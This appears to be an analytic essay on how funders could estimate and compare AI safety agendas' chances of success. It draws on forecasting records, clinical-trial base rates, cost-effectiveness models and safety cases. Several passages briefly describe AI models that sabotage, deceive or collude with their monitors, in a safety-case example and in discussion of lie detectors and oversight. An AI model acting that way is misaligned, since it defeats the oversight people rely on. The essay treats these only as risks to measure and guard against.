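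Prieto also calculated a Brier score, the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy scored 0.217, which is only a little better than always saying 50%. The score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

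0.217 ≈ 0.004 + 0.250 − 0.037

The uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, which was about half the time. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated the events that happened from those that did not, and could have been as high as 0.25. Staff were therefore good at judging how uncertain they were overall, but much worse at telling which predictions would come true. Someone who gives every agenda a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated if half of them succeed, but their forecasts won't help anyone choose between agendas. Prieto reports that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and thinks better resolution would take much more time.

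These results may overstate the staff's accuracy, because the person who made a prediction usually also scored it. About half of the predictions were for no more than two years ahead, and only 13% were for four years ahead or more. The longer-range predictions were about as accurate as the others, perhaps because staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard.

GiveWell, which funds global health programmes, found a similar pattern in 198 of its own forecasts (*Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 2024). Events that its researchers thought unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. A funder can partly correct for this by moving each estimate towards 50%. GiveWell and its grantees also often underestimated how long work would take.

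GiveWell's more recent estimates of what some of its grants achieved were much further from its expectations. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* estimates that a $17 million grant for vaccination incentives in Nigeria prevented 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 GiveWell had projected. A grant for vitamin A supplements, also in Nigeria, prevented about 450 deaths instead of 2,200. Surveys found that many children received the supplements, although GiveWell has doubts about how the charity ran the surveys. GiveWell's larger mistake was overestimating the supplements' effect, because fewer children lacked vitamin A than it had assumed and more would have received supplements anyway.

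In terms of the formula for gain, GiveWell had overestimated the difference between P(S | X) and P(S | not X), where S is a child's survival. A grant to advise Tanzania's government shows why this difference is hard to estimate for policy work. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better*, the share of health facilities stocking a pneumonia drug rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards this, so GiveWell could not be sure how much the advice had contributed. A group that campaigned for an AI law would have the same difficulty estimating its contribution after the law passed.

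### Researchers forecasting their own trials

Funders have some distance from the work, but the odds given for an agenda usually come from the people pursuing it. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials for four probabilities about their own trial. The researchers received 740 replies, from about one in six of those asked, and then waited for the outcomes. They left out the results for one of the four events, a high rate of serious side effects, because trials report these inconsistently.

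| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened | Leaders' Brier score | Score from using the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive main result | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Recruits as many patients as planned | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finishes on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

On recruitment and timing, the trial leaders' forecasts were less accurate than guessing 50% every time. They would have done far better by looking up how often earlier trials finished on time and using that rate as their forecast.

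The leaders' forecasts of the scientific result were more useful than their Brier score suggests. In a random pair of trials, one with a positive result and one without, the leader of the positive trial gave the higher probability about three times in four. When one trial finished on time and the other didn't, the leader of the on-time trial gave the higher probability of finishing on time in only 55% of pairs. A funder might therefore learn something from which researchers are most confident in their ideas, but little from their forecasts of when they will finish.

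### Counting thousands of drugs

Drug companies can estimate a new drug's chances by counting what happened to earlier ones. Drugs go through three phases of human trials, which mainly test safety in phase I and then test whether the drug works. Companies then apply for approval. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the share that passed each stage between 2014 and 2023:

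0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 = 0.067

About one in fifteen drugs entering phase I therefore reached the market. Multiplying these rates does not require the phases to be independent, because each rate covers only the drugs that passed the previous phase. A drug's chance of reaching the market rises to 14% once it passes phase I and 51% once it passes phase II, so a company can run a small trial before deciding whether to pay for a large one.

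Base rates can mislead even when they come from a lot of data, because they change over time. According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the 6.7% success rate comes from 10,954 programmes, each testing one drug for one disease, and is down from 7.9% three years earlier. Success in phase I fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40%, partly because companies now abandon a drug sooner when early signs suggest it isn't working. A company that relied on the older phase I rate would have been far too optimistic.

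Researchers also disagree about how to count. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates came from fairly small samples in databases curated by the industry, and used data on more than 21,000 compounds instead. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, questioned the usual benchmark of 10% because of how others had calculated it. A review of studies going back to the 1960s, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found failure rates of about 80% to 91%, so success has ranged from roughly 9% to 20%. (Several of its authors belong to groups that oppose animal testing, which bears more on their explanation of the failures than on the count.)

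AI safety has nothing like this. Suppose a funder found five past projects similar to a proposed one, and one had succeeded. If we assume, as Prieto did when calculating error bars, that every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the true rate has a 90% chance of being between 6% and 58%. With 20 successes in 100 projects, the range would be 14% to 27%. A funder could count OpenAI's Superalignment team and the interpretability goals in Anthropic's roadmap as two cases, but would struggle to find 100.

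### Why experts should be asked about several budgets

When there are too few past cases to calculate a success rate, researchers can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. The interviewer defines the outcome and the date precisely, asks each expert why it might and might not happen, and checks that the answers are consistent. Many interviewers ask for a high and a low estimate before a best guess, because people who start with one number tend to stay close to it.

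Researchers who study energy policy use this method to help governments decide how much to spend on technologies such as solar cells and batteries. They ask how likely a technology is to reach a certain cost by a certain year under several levels of research funding. The same question would suit a safety agenda. In this invented example, two experts estimate the chance of achieving X:

| Yearly budget | Expert A | Expert B |
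|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10% | 45% |
| $50 million | 30% | 50% |
| $200 million | 40% | 52% |

A single probability of success doesn't show how much difference more funding would make. Expert A thinks that raising the budget from $10 million to $50 million would add 20 percentage points to the probability of success, while Expert B thinks it would add only 5. Both expect much less from each dollar beyond $50 million. A funder who asked only about a $50 million budget wouldn't learn any of this, and Expert B would seem to make the better case for funding.

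Asking experts for the probability of success at several budgets also makes some kinds of bias less harmful. If Expert A's estimates are five percentage points too high at every budget, the estimated gain from a larger budget is still right. But if the bias grows with the budget, the estimated gain will be too large, which is a real danger when the experts hope to receive the money. The funder can choose only one budget, so nobody will find out whether the estimates for the others were correct.

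The budgets should also be ones the project might actually get, since OpenAI reportedly gave its Superalignment team far less computing power than it had promised.

### Experts who could not change each other's minds

Elicitation works less well when the experts disagree by a factor of more than a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The project followed a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters had failed to agree. The concerned group, all experts in a relevant field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly skilled general forecasters, gave 0.12%.

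Neither group moved much towards the other during the project. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point.

A sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% would need very strong evidence to raise it to 20%, so staying near the lower figure need not be stubbornness. The odds at 20% are about 200 times the odds at 0.12%, so the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A consistent sceptic also can't expect to see such evidence. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities the sceptic might hold later, so the sceptic must put the chance of ever being persuaded to go to 20% or higher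 at no more than 0.12 / 20, or 0.6%.

Part of the disagreement was about speed. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out that some of the sceptics also saw a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. Over that period, and for a broader set of very bad outcomes, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Forecasts of how fast AI will improve can be checked much sooner.

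### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

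| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

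The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

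The many misses in the same direction are not independent, so they count more like one bad guess than several. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate seen since 2024. Many of his own forecasts assumed a rate between the old and new ones, so they were all too low when the new rate continued.

Scoring the forecasts in October also made underestimates easier to find. A forecast for December can be proved too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be proved too high until December. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment so far.

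These errors are a problem for safety agendas when combined with the trial leaders' optimism about dates. Suppose a team expects to achieve X in three years and expects dangerous AI in four. If the work takes 50% longer than expected and dangerous AI arrives 25% sooner, X comes 18 months too late. Faster AI may also speed up the safety work, as it did when Anthropic's agents worked on training a strong model with a weaker one, so the two errors may partly cancel out. But a funder can take little reassurance from a forecast that an agenda will finish a year before dangerous AI arrives.

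### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting. Metaculus runs regular contests between AI forecasting bots and a team of ten professional forecasters. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 contest, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions about events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus compared their team with a team of the ten best bots.

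The bot team trailed the professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 would appear by luck about 94% of the time, so the summer contest was effectively a tie. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

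Other comparisons gave similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a likely tie on a different set of questions. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) noted that in August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. AFP reported that they held the top two when the contest ended in September.

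Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes that AI has caught up. Its *Not So Fast* says that AI models have not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it grants that the sample is small. It also cites Metaculus as finding that professionals win "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but not in 2026. Its better objection is that Metaculus asks only about the near future. A bot that can predict Tesla's deliveries three months ahead may be no better than anyone else at predicting whether a treaty will last ten years.

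Even so, AI forecasters could help with the weakness that Prieto found. Grant staff rarely have hours to spend on each prediction, but a bot can research hundreds of milestones and estimate the chance of reaching each one at several budgets. A funder could first test the bot on past grants whose results became known after its training data ended. With older results, the bot might repeat what was in its training data instead of forecasting.

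### What carries over to safety agendas

These records support putting probabilities on near-term milestones, such as whether an interpretability tool will pass a particular audit by the end of 2027 or whether two governments will agree to chip inspections by 2028. Until AI safety has a longer record of its own, the sensible starting assumption is that its researchers are about as optimistic as clinical trial leaders, especially about dates.

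Estimates of P(S | X) are much harder to check, because the AI transition happens only once. Suppose one forecaster gives success a 90% chance after X and another gives it 60%. If the transition then goes well, that is only 1.5 times as likely on the first forecast as on the second, which is very weak evidence about who was right. If it goes badly, there may be nobody left to assess the forecasts.

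A good record of forecasting milestones also doesn't show that someone can estimate P(S | X). GiveWell's researchers were fairly well calibrated about events during grants, but their estimate of one grant's effect was wrong by a factor of almost five, even though their field has surveys, randomised trials and long experience of what prevents children's deaths. Forecasters of AI takeover have none of these to correct their estimates.

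How much uncertainty about P(S | X) matters depends on the decision. Suppose a grant would raise P(X) from 20% to 25%, and the chance of success without X is 5%. If P(S | X) could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, the grant adds between 0.75 and 3.75 percentage points to the chance of success. A funder choosing between two teams that pursue the same X can ignore this fivefold range, because it applies equally to both, and compare only how much each team would raise P(X). But interpretability and a treaty would raise the chance of success by different amounts if achieved, so a funder choosing between them has to estimate both amounts, and nobody has a track record of making either estimate.

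## Weighing chances of success against costs

A funder with a limited budget also has to consider what each agenda costs. Cost-effectiveness is the gain divided by the cost, measured here as the percentage points that an agenda adds to the overall chance of success per million dollars. In the earlier example, funding the necessary condition X added 2 points and funding the helpful condition Y added 4. Suppose that X costs $50 million and Y costs $200 million:

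X: 2 / 50 = 0.04 points per million dollars

Y: 4 / 200 = 0.02 points per million dollars

Y adds more in total, but X adds twice as much per dollar. A funder with $200 million should still choose Y if there is nothing else worth buying. X is better if the $150 million left after funding it can add more than 2 points elsewhere, which requires only about 0.013 points per million dollars.

### Costs other than money

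Researchers are often harder to find than money. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argues that many people now joining large safety organisations would achieve more by starting organisations that bring others into the field. If so, the field gives up more than a salary when someone is hired to work on an agenda.

Suppose X needs 60 experienced researchers and Y needs 40. X then adds 0.03 points per researcher and Y adds 0.10, so Y is ahead again. To account for both money and researchers' time, the funder must put a dollar value on each researcher's time beyond the salary. In this example, Y is the better choice if taking a researcher away from other safety work costs the field more than $1.25 million. Computing power raises the same problem, because a company can't use the same chips for both oversight research and serving customers.

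Some side effects lower the chance of success, so a funder should subtract them from the gain instead of adding them to the cost. A method that makes models follow instructions better also makes them more useful, which may speed up AI development. If an agenda adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success but brings dangerous AI forward by three months, and each month lost takes away half a point, the net gain is half a point.

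Safety work can also do more harm than good, in which case it isn't worth doing even if it takes few resources. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a cost-effectiveness model by a first-year university student, advised people not to start a career in the field until they could explain why past safety work had done harm and how they would avoid doing more.

### Agendas that reinforce or replace each other

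If Y helps only when X also comes about, the two agendas reinforce each other, and funding both adds 7 points instead of 6. Once the funder has paid for X, Y adds 5 points instead of 4, or 0.025 points per million. A funder who requires at least 0.023 points per million would reject Y alone but should accept it after funding X.

Other agendas are substitutes, meaning that funding one makes funding another less valuable. Suppose two teams are each trying to build a reliable lie detector for AI models, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding if funded and no chance otherwise. The overall chance of success is 30% if at least one detector works and 10% if neither does. The first grant adds 10 percentage points to the overall chance, and the second adds 5, because half the time the first team's detector works anyway. If both teams rely on the same idea and would succeed or fail together, the second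 grant adds nothing.

Progress on one agenda tends to make another more valuable when success needs both, and less valuable when either is enough. A treaty that gives researchers ten more years is worth more if they have good ways to use the time. Interpretability tools and realistic behavioural tests are closer to substitutes, because both can catch deceptive models.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and surviving it if it does. If each layer independently fails 20% of the time, all three fail 0.8% of the time. Halving the failure rate of one layer removes 0.4 percentage points of risk, but halving a second then removes only 0.2. A funder who evaluated the two improvements separately and added the results would expect them to remove 0.8 points,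 which is the entire risk.

### How much research a dollar buys

People have built models of several steps between a grant and its effect on the world. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and helps others enter the field, modelled the first step in 2023 by estimating how much extra safety research various programmes produce.

The model's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is a year of work by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models resist inputs designed to fool them. A professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of a scientist, and work on a more relevant topic can count ten or a hundred times as much. The model then subtracts the work the same people would have done without the programme.

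| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting hidden flaws in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Funding a talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
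| Atlas, a fellowship for young students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event does better than direct funding mainly because it costs about $15 per participant, while the scientist costs $500,000. The event's $5,200 pays for about 350 people, and in the model each adds about 0.4 research years on average. The Center for AI Safety assumed a very slight shift in what participants worked on afterwards, but the shift lasts for years and many participants were professors. Direct funding would do as well only if the estimate for the event were 170 times too high, which it could be if almost nobody changed topic. Nobody could spend a million dollars at this rate, because that would take about 190 such events.

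The estimated value of programmes for students also depends heavily on the research discount rate. The model treats research done a year from now as 20% less valuable than research done today, partly because early work can shape a field while it is small. At that rate, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks research gains 20% in value each year, because later researchers can study more advanced models, would value a research year today at only 0.23 of one then, which is lower by a factor of 26.

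The Center for AI Safety did not estimate how much its programmes reduced the risk, because that would have required strong assumptions about what the research achieves. A funder can use the model to compare a workshop with a prize, but not with a campaign for a treaty, because the model assigns no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists. It also leaves out interactions between programmes.

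### How much research raises the chance of achieving X

Estimating how much additional effort would raise P(X) is hard because nobody knows how difficult X is. Cotton-Barratt suggests assuming that the total effort needed is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude up to some limit. Each doubling of the total effort then adds the same amount to P(X).

Suppose an agenda has received $100 million so far and has a 50% chance of achieving X by the time the total reaches $10 billion, a hundred times as much. Then

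rise in P(X) per doubling = 0.5 × ln 2 / ln 100 = 0.075

The next $100 million adds 7.5 percentage points to P(X). The 7.5 points after that would cost $200 million, and the next 7.5 would cost $400 million, so cost-effectiveness halves with each step.

Misjudging an agenda's difficulty matters less than one might expect. If the agenda needs ten times more money than estimated to reach a 50% chance of success, doubling its funding still adds 5 percentage points instead of 7.5. Exceptions include problems that are impossible and problems that no amount of money can solve soon. Safety agendas may well fall into the second group, because dangerous AI could arrive before the money has had time to produce results.

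This approach favours neglected work, sometimes over AI safety itself. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, compared AI safety with preparing for a worldwide loss of electricity. In the less favourable of their two models, the first money spent on preparation was about 99% likely to be the better use of a dollar, but by the 30 millionth dollar the figure had fallen to about 50%. (Denkenberger co-founded a group that works on such preparation.)

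Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used the same idea to compare work that helps if human-level AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes 20 to 70 years from now. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three ratios. Their median answers were that early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, that work done now would be 1.5 times as useful for early AI, and that the late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives the value of work on early AI relative to late AI:

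0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The early problem was less likely but more neglected, so work on it was about three times as valuable. A second model assumed that today's work attracts more work later, so that what matters is how much work each problem has received already. The researchers' median answer was that the late problem had received three times as much:

0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Work on late AI is now estimated to be about 1.5 times as valuable. The conclusion therefore depends on whether research attracts more research and on whose estimates are used. Estimates of how much more work the late problem would receive ranged from 1.4 to 30 times, and Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's answers with another's could reverse the ranking.

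Later events have changed the first ratio most. "Early" meant before about 2035. Someone who now thinks human-level AI is four times as likely to arrive by then as in the following fifty years would replace 0.22 with 4. With the other medians unchanged, the two models would give factors of 60 and 12 in favour of early AI. The other medians are also out of date because far more people now work on the early problem, which would lower the factor of 60.

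### Projects that do nothing or make things worse

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published a model in 2023 that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of human extinction. It simulates each project many times with different inputs. In some simulations the project fails, and in some it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened.

For a multibillion-dollar AI safety project, the default settings give a 97.3% chance of no effect at all. If the project does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it, by 30% as much. The expected benefit, as a share of what the project would achieve if it certainly worked, is

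0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.016

Leaving out the chance of backfire would raise the estimate only from 1.6% to 1.9%. The 2.7% chance of having any effect matters far more, because doubling it doubles the estimate. The expected benefit would fall to zero if a backfire did 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good, instead of 0.3 times as much. That is conceivable for a treaty that collapsed and left the world with far more computing power.

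Some readers thought a 2.7% chance was much too low for billions of dollars. One of the model's developers replied that money makes no difference if alignment is too hard for any budget, or so easy that people will solve it anyway. The developer added that even between these extremes, someone has to persuade AI companies to use the solution. But the developer conceded that the chance of having some effect should perhaps be higher, and the chance that the effect would be good somewhat lower.

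When Rethink Priorities converted lower extinction risk into a quantity of future welfare, the result depended mostly on how long humanity's descendants survive and how fast they settle other star systems. With 150,000 simulations per run, the average value of a project switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and it stabilized only with billions of simulations. To see why, suppose a project changes the outcome in one future out of 100,000. A run of 150,000 simulations would include only 1.5 such futures on average, and about a fifth of runs would include none.

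These two inputs affect the choice between safety agendas mainly if one agenda is more likely to backfire in the futures where the most is at stake. Rethink Priorities' model draws each input independently, but the organisation warns that such a correlation could make a project's expected value massively negative.

### How much risk would justify a delay?

The largest drawback of a slowdown is probably the delay to AI's benefits, and the $10 billion or less for Plan A's monitoring equipment is small by comparison. Economists compare such a delay with a risk to life by putting a money value on both. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the figure of about $10 million per life that US agencies apply to safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

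Jones assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount to spend in this example is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

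A simple check shows that 15.8% is too high. With GDP of $85,000 per person, it would cost each person about $134,000 over the decade for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000. The model appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in decades of GDP. If both are in years, even the first dollars spent bring only about $35,000 of benefit per $85,000, so the main example justifies no spending. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk is above about 2.5%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so substantial spending is still justified for anyone who accepts those figures.

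Jones does not calculate the effect of delaying AI, but the same assumptions give a rough answer. If AI arrives a year later, people live one more year at today's standard of living and one fewer at the highest standard they would have reached. Jones assumes that extra money matters less to people as they get richer, and under the paper's formula even unlimited wealth makes a year better by no more than one extra year of today's consumption. A life is worth about 180 years of consumption, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1/180, or 0.56 percentage points.

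AI might also save lives. If 0.5% of people die during the delay from diseases that AI would have cured, the delay has to lower the risk by 1.06 points to be worthwhile. Jones found in an earlier paper that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Giving weight to future people lowers the requirement. One of Jones's variations counts a future generation as large as the present one, which triples the value of avoiding extinction and would bring the requirement down to 0.35 points.

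If we ignore future people, a ten-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 10.6 percentage points to be worthwhile. Lifland's estimates put the risk of AI takeover 47 points lower under Plan A than in a race, which would be more than enough if takeover usually meant extinction. But someone who thinks a race carries a 2% risk of extinction could justify a delay of less than two years, even if it removed all of that risk.

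If advanced AI would protect people from other disasters, delaying it also leaves them exposed for longer, as *Differential technological development* points out. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and AI would remove that danger, each year of delay has to lower the risk from AI by another 0.1 percentage points to compensate. Jones also cites economists who think faster growth may be best because it would get humanity through a dangerous period quickly, and others who show that delay can be best when a technology's harm is irreversible.

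### When to pay for a study first

These estimates are so uncertain that a funder may do better to improve one of them before spending the main budget. Suppose spending $50 million on agenda X is equally likely to add 4 percentage points to the chance of success or nothing, an average of 2. Spending the same money on agenda Z would reliably add 1.5 points. Without more information, the funder should choose X.

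A $2 million study could show whether X works. The funder would then choose X if it does and Z if it doesn't, for an average gain of 2.75 points. Paying for the study leaves $48 million for the agenda, which reduces the average gain to about 2.64 points if it shrinks in proportion to the funding. The study therefore adds 0.64 points for $2 million, or 0.32 per million, which is eight times X's average gain per million.

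A study is valuable only if its result could change the decision. If Z added nothing, the funder would choose X whatever the result, unless the money had a good use outside these agendas. The study also has to be accurate enough. If it is right 80% of the time, it raises the average gain from 2 points to 2.35, before subtracting the study's cost. If it is right only 60% of the time, X still adds 1.6 points on average after a bad result, which is more than Z's 1.5, so the funder would choose X anyway.

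In Rethink Priorities' model, the value of research into better projects depends partly on how much money it would redirect. A $2 million study makes no sense for a $5 million grant, because it would use up 40% of the money and even a perfect answer would add only 0.075 points.

For AI safety, the time a study takes may matter more than its price. In the Center for AI Safety's model, whatever a funder buys a year later is worth 20% less. At that rate, a year-long study reduces the gain from 2.64 points to 2.11, hardly better than funding X at once. At a 30% discount rate, which the Center also considered plausible, the gain falls to 1.85 and the study does more harm than good. Funders who expect dangerous AI within a few years should therefore prefer studies that take weeks, such as asking experts what an agenda could achieve at several budgets.

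A small pilot project can also serve as a study, but its failure is hard to interpret. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who tries approaches of unknown quality to a problem of unknown difficulty, so a failure could mean either that the approach is bad or that the problem is hard. For example, the disappointing results from sparse autoencoders may mean that the method is poor, or that nobody will be able to reverse-engineer a large model.

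Suppose there is a 50% chance that no approach can work, and that otherwise each approach has an independent 50% chance of working. The chance that the problem is unsolvable rises to 67% after one failed pilot and 80% after two. The chance that the next approach works falls from 25% at the start to 17% and then to 10%. A funder should stop when that chance is too low to justify the cost of another pilot.

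## How an agenda could state its chances

A funder deciding whether to pay for another pilot needs to know what the researchers expected from the last one. AI safety researchers rarely publish these expectations. The field's most complete public record, a yearly catalogue of technical agendas, has no entry for an agenda's chance of success.

### What agendas report now

The catalogue's 2024 edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, gives most agendas a one-sentence summary and a theory of change, which is a short account of how the work could make AI safer. It also lists the problems the agenda might help with, some of the people involved, the approximate number of full-time staff, recent papers, published criticisms, funders and announced funding. Its compilers spent about an hour on each entry and warned that "activity is not the same as progress".

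The closest thing to a probability is a field called "target case", which shows how hard a version of the alignment problem the agenda is meant to address. The compilers chose "pessimistic" for interpretability and "optimistic" for the ordinary training that AI companies use to improve their models' behaviour. But an agenda designed for a pessimistic case may still be very unlikely to succeed in it.

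Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) allowed about two hours per entry and kept most of the same fields. It includes guesses about which problems each agenda would affect "if it succeeded", but no estimate of how likely the agenda is to succeed. It does list the probabilities of doom stated by leaders of five AI companies, which range from about 0% to 25%.

Outsiders would struggle to add the missing figures. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, had a field for qualities such as trustworthy leadership and secrecy, but the compilers could only put a question mark there in at least one entry. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), someone from the company AE Studio complained that the titles of all three outputs in the company's entry appeared to be invented. The people who run an agenda can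 describe it better than outsiders can, but they may not be better at judging its odds.

The catalogue also has a "graveyard" of inactive agendas. If the compilers recorded what each one had tried to achieve and why it ended, researchers could begin to estimate a base rate of success.

### MIRI's challenge to AI companies

In late 2022 Yudkowsky and Soares praised OpenAI for publishing its approach to alignment research, although they disagreed with the approach. In a post that their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote for them, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. The plans could branch where the companies were uncertain and could leave out sensitive details. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had a plan, even a secret one.

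Their main argument was that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place. People can then notice when two assumptions conflict, or when new evidence undermines one of them. A commenter replied that it would be very surprising if the companies had done little strategic thinking, but less surprising if they had not agreed on a strategy or written it down.

The companies have only partly met the challenge. Arb Research lists the 2025 roadmap as Google DeepMind's public alignment agenda. It lists none for OpenAI and refers readers to the personal views of Boaz Barak, who works there and at Harvard. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He described his research as an attempt to make alignment improve faster. A funder would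 also want to know how much faster it must improve, and how likely that is.

Anthropic has four documents on the list, including one that Arb Research calls "an old vague view". Another, *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, describes itself as a "tasting menu" of open problems, many of which Anthropic was not working on. In 2026 the company published a roadmap with dated goals, though it later retired the interpretability goal.

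MIRI did not ask the companies for odds, so a plan could fully meet MIRI's challenge without showing which assumptions the company doubted most.

### Models to borrow from

George Heilmeier, who ran the US defence research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to assess every proposed research programme. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* requires researchers to state their aim without jargon and explain how people pursue it today, what is new about their approach and why they think it will succeed. They also describe who would benefit, the risks, cost and time needed, and the mid-term and final "exams" that would show whether the programme had worked.

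These questions cover much of what a safety funder needs. The final exam is a test of X, and the benefit corresponds to the difference between P(S | X) and P(S | not X). But researchers can explain why they expect to succeed without revealing whether they think the chance is 20% or 80%. A funder could add a question asking for that probability. The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?* describes how agencies modelled on DARPA have used the list to choose programmes. One of them, the health agency ARPA-H (2024), has added questions about equal access and possible misuse.

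Another model is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* points out that a safety case can give developers a rule for stopping: if they can't make a convincing case, they don't deploy the system.

Developers can make a safety case more informative by stating their confidence in each claim. Suppose a company argues that a model can't do serious damage because a monitor will notice sabotage (95% confidence), the monitor will not collude with the model (90%), and staff will respond to alarms in time (98%). If the argument needs all three claims, the chance that it holds can't be higher than 90%, the confidence in its weakest claim, or lower than 83%, because the three chances of failure add up to 17%. The company can calculate this range without knowing how the claims depend on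 each other. More evidence about collusion would be the most useful, because that claim is the least certain.

The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of Engels and colleagues' paper on oversight, wants AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligence. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*. His own estimate was 90%. He hopes that if several companies used the same method, their results would create political pressure for safety measures. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring how often oversight fails in settings more realistic than their games, and using that rate as the estimate.

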